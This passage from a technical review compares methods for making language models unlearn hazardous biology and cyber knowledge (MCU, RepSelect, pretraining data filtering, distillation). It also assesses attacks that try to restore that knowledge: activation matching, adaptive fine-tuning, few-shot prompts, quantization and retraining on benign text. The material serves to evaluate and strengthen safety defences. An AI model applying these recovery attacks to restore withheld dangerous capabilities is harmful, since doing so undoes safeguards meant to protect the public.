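MCU changes representations, so an attacker might do better by repairing the representations directly than by training on text. To find out, Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker both the unlearned model and the original. The attack trains the unlearned model so that its MLP activations on T come close to the original's, as measured by mean squared error. The table shows accuracy on V, with the results of ordinary retraining on T (RTT) from the main experiments for comparison:

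| Questions | Method | Before attack (%) | After activation matching (%) | After ordinary RTT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Gradient ascent | 25.2 | 58.6 | 57.0 |
| Cyber | MLP Breaking + CIR | 19.1 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| Cyber | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.8 | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| Biology | Gradient ascent | 35.1 | 64.7 | 69.0 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.5 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 23.9 | 28.0 | 26.4 |

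An attacker who holds the original model already has the knowledge, so this attack is useful only as a diagnosis. It tests the earlier worry that unlearning might shift every token in much the same way, so that a single correction learned on T would also work on V. The attacker can see exactly what is missing on T, so such a correction should be easy to learn. But accuracy with MCU stays close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that MCU's changes are not a simple common shift.

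Xiao and colleagues infer that the attacker restored the dominant components but couldn't reconstruct the minor ones. They report only accuracies for this attack, and the evidence would be stronger if we knew how closely the attack matched the original activations on T. Recovery ratios for each component could have been used to check this. Squared error can also fall a lot while small differences remain. If the activations are off by 2 along a dominant component and by 0.2 along a minor one, correcting the first removes 99% of the squared error.

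They call this a strictly stronger threat model than RTT. The attacker does have more access, but the attack recovered less than RTT from both robust models on the cyber questions. The advantage of MCU is also smaller than the relearning gaps suggest (2.9 points with MCU and 16.6 without), because the model without MCU started well below chance accuracy. Relearn accuracy is 7.1 points lower with MCU on cyber (about 41 test questions) and 3.8 points lower on biology (about 29).

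### Attacks confined to RepSelect's directions

Sondej and colleagues designed their adaptive attack around RepSelect's damping step. The attacker estimates the strong gradient directions from its own data and damps them in its own updates, which concentrates the attack where RepSelect made its changes. Scores are average probabilities for the tokens of the right answer or, for animal abuse, of the harmful reply. The table gives the highest score over ten passes:

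| Model and task | Before attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

The adaptive attack always recovers less than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage, and that a rational attacker would fine-tune normally.

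I think the attack is weak by design, and their own control results point the same way.

The researchers also ran the attack on models unlearned with existing methods, and it barely worked on those. On Qwen3.5-9B, RMU had lowered the animal-abuse score to 0.034, and the attack raised it only to 0.048, compared with 0.142 for a model without unlearning. Yet Sondej and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning almost fully reverses existing methods on this dataset. Since the attack restored little of what RMU suppressed, its failure against RepSelect is weak evidence that RepSelect removed anything.

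The confinement explains much of this weakness. The attacker's gradient is largest along the strong directions, so damping them discards most of the training signal. The confinement also prevents fine-tuning from restoring an answer indirectly, through directions that RepSelect left alone. More training would probably not have helped, since the researchers tuned the learning rate until recovery levelled off within the ten passes.

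A second version of the attack removes the 512 strongest directions completely and trains only in what remains. It also recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning (2.7% against 3.8%). The researchers tried three step sizes. Larger steps recovered no more, and the largest destroyed the model. They report this version only for RepSelect, so there is no control for how much it would recover against a weaker method.

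Both versions of the attack use knowledge of the defence to remove something from ordinary fine-tuning. A harder test would let the attacker keep the strong directions and use that knowledge to make better progress along the weak ones. Sondej and colleagues invite other researchers to design more adaptive attacks, and note that limited compute restricted their own attacks to two models and two datasets.

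### What Proposition 1 guarantees

The overlap formula $\epsilon_k$ given earlier comes from a mathematical result about RepSelect, Proposition 1.

The assumption that the defender's update avoids the strongest directions is an idealization, because RepSelect only damps the update along them. More importantly, a small overlap between the defender's and attacker's updates doesn't guarantee that the knowledge stays suppressed. Suppose that the inputs for all forget-set tokens are close to (10, 1), with the strong direction first. Unlearning changes only the weight on the weak direction, by −5, which lowers the output by 5. An attacker can cancel this by changing only the weight on the strong direction, by 0.5, even though the two updates don't overlap at all.

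The adaptive attacks are also evidence against overlap as the explanation for RepSelect's robustness. Their updates lie largely or wholly in RepSelect's directions, so they overlap with the defence far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. If overlap determined recovery, these attacks should have recovered more knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning, but they recovered less.

A remark after the proposition extends the argument to ordinary abilities. An update that avoids the strong directions has no effect on inputs that lie entirely within them, so the model's other knowledge is safe to the extent that retain-set inputs lie there. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the first 400 principal components of the biology text account for only about 28% of the retain-set variance in layer 10. RepSelect damps 512 directions, which are not quite the principal components, but the guarantee probably still leaves most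 of the variance uncovered. Something else, such as the small size of its update, must explain why RepSelect does only limited damage in practice.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Someone who can only send text to a model can't fine-tune it, but can put worked examples in the prompt. Sondej and colleagues tested this few-shot attack with five or ten examples about facts or requests outside the test set. Some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B are:

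| Task | Method | No examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No unlearning | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.549 |
| Biology | NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 | 0.544 |
| Biology | RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| Biology | RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Animal abuse | No unlearning | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Animal abuse | RMU | 0.004 | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| Animal abuse | Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
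| Animal abuse | RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

Five examples in the prompt almost completely undo NPO on the biology questions, without any change to the weights. RepSelect's scores hardly change, and the same is true on Qwen3.5-9B. RepSelect's lead is narrow on animal abuse, where gradient difference also holds up well.

The researchers tuned every method again for the few-shot test, so these RepSelect models differ from the ones attacked with fine-tuning. On animal abuse, the RepSelect model in the fine-tuning test scored 0.128 before any attack, and the one in the few-shot test scored 0.000. The second model suppresses the behaviour far more strongly, so the first may not share its resistance to prompting.

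The biology scores are also hard to interpret. The results table labels them as accuracy, which would be about 0.25 for guessing among four options, but the appendix describes them as an average probability for the answer's tokens. Without unlearning or examples, Qwen3.5-9B scores only 0.102, so 0.25 can't be the floor. A score of 0.000 could mean that the model has lost the answer or that it no longer replies in the expected format.

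### Rounded weights and harmless text

Knowledge can also return by accident. People often quantize a model to save memory, which means rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and the nearest available values are 0.4 and 0.5, both versions round to 0.4 and the change disappears. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose is another possible route. Sondej and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.1-8B with the biology questions, and measured the average probability of the answer's tokens:

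| Attack | No unlearning (%) | NPO (%) | RepSelect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on biology web pages | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on related forget-set facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |

RepSelect gains at most 0.1 points from rounding or harmless text. This is reassuring for a developer worried about accidents, but these attacks had little to recover from NPO either. The experimenters stopped every method at the same small amount of damage to ordinary text, and NPO had lowered the probability by only 2.3 points within that limit. The table therefore doesn't show that the attacks could have worked in this setting.

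The harmless text here was also less targeted. The attacker had 282 general biology pages, whereas Hu and colleagues gave their attacker background passages related to the test questions.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test MCU against quantization or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce what it was trained to withhold. Sondej and colleagues also leave out jailbreaks, arguing that they target training to refuse requests, which unlearning doesn't use. Xiao and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which adversarial prompts recovered unlearned information, and they warn developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety.

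### Models that never learned the material

A developer who controls pretraining can keep the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two suspect terms from a list. The stricter version removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a small language model reviews the flagged documents in the last stage of training and keeps the harmless ones.

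The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by Circuit Breakers and a related method. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid the protection from Circuit Breakers. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

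This attack is much larger than the ones on MCU and RepSelect. It also differs in kind because the attacker's papers cover the tested field, so a rising score may reflect new learning, which RTT tries to exclude. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 can probably run more. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

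Their work also shows a flaw in the biology questions. Always choosing the longest option gives 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so an attack could raise accuracy without restoring any knowledge of biology. One of their attacks, which disturbs a model's internal representations, worked surprisingly well on filtered models when the models could see all the options, but failed when the researchers scored each answer separately. They suspect the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. RepSelect's questions have answers shorter than 60 characters, which should limit the benefit of choosing the longest option.

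The filtered models could still answer when the prompt included a passage that gave the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by such a prompt. The few-shot test of RepSelect doesn't cover this case, because the examples in that test concern other facts. Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge better than tendencies such as toxicity, where earlier results were mixed.

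### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Developers can't retrain a model if they can't afford it or can't label all the data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper substitute. They first asked whether making a model behave exactly as if it had never learned something is enough to remove the knowledge. In one setting, they trained a small model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost exactly.

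When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs. This third model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while only one still has the unwanted ability in its weights.

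This suggests a two-step procedure in which the developer unlearns by a standard method, then distils the result by training a randomly initialized student to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Lee and colleagues tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the outputs as uninformative as possible. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, sometimes nearly to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. It worked less well when the first step had gone badly. On arithmetic, RMU left the unlearned model with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep, against 80% for the uninformative-output method, and its student was less robust.

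To save compute, they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again from random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. Distillation then repairs the student. A higher $\alpha$ makes the student more robust but takes more training. At the strongest setting, the student matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The researchers report that the method also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP.

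Distillation doesn't depend on any theory of where knowledge is stored, because the noise damages the whole network and the student recovers only what it can learn from the teacher's outputs. Its success is therefore compatible with the spectral account and with any other theory that places the surviving knowledge in the old weights.

The approaches differ greatly in cost and in how severely researchers have tested them:

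| Approach | Attack | Compared with a model that never learned the material? | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 100 passes over about 350 to 490 sentences (WMDP) | No | About 200 training steps (WMDP) |
| RepSelect | 10 passes over 282 to 447 sentences (WMDP) | No | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Data filtering | Up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | The filtered model is one | Full pretraining, plus less than 1% for the filter |
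| Noise and distillation, strongest setting | Fine-tuning on the forget set | Yes | 60% to 80% of retraining |

Sondej and colleagues present their results as evidence that unlearning can be robust without the large amount of compute that distillation requires. This is hard to judge without a comparison to a model that never learned the material, but O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and unfiltered models. Researchers could apply MCU or RepSelect to the unfiltered model, then run the same RTT attack on it and on the filtered one. If the unlearned model recovered more of V, the difference would be a direct estimate of the knowledge that unlearning had failed to remove.
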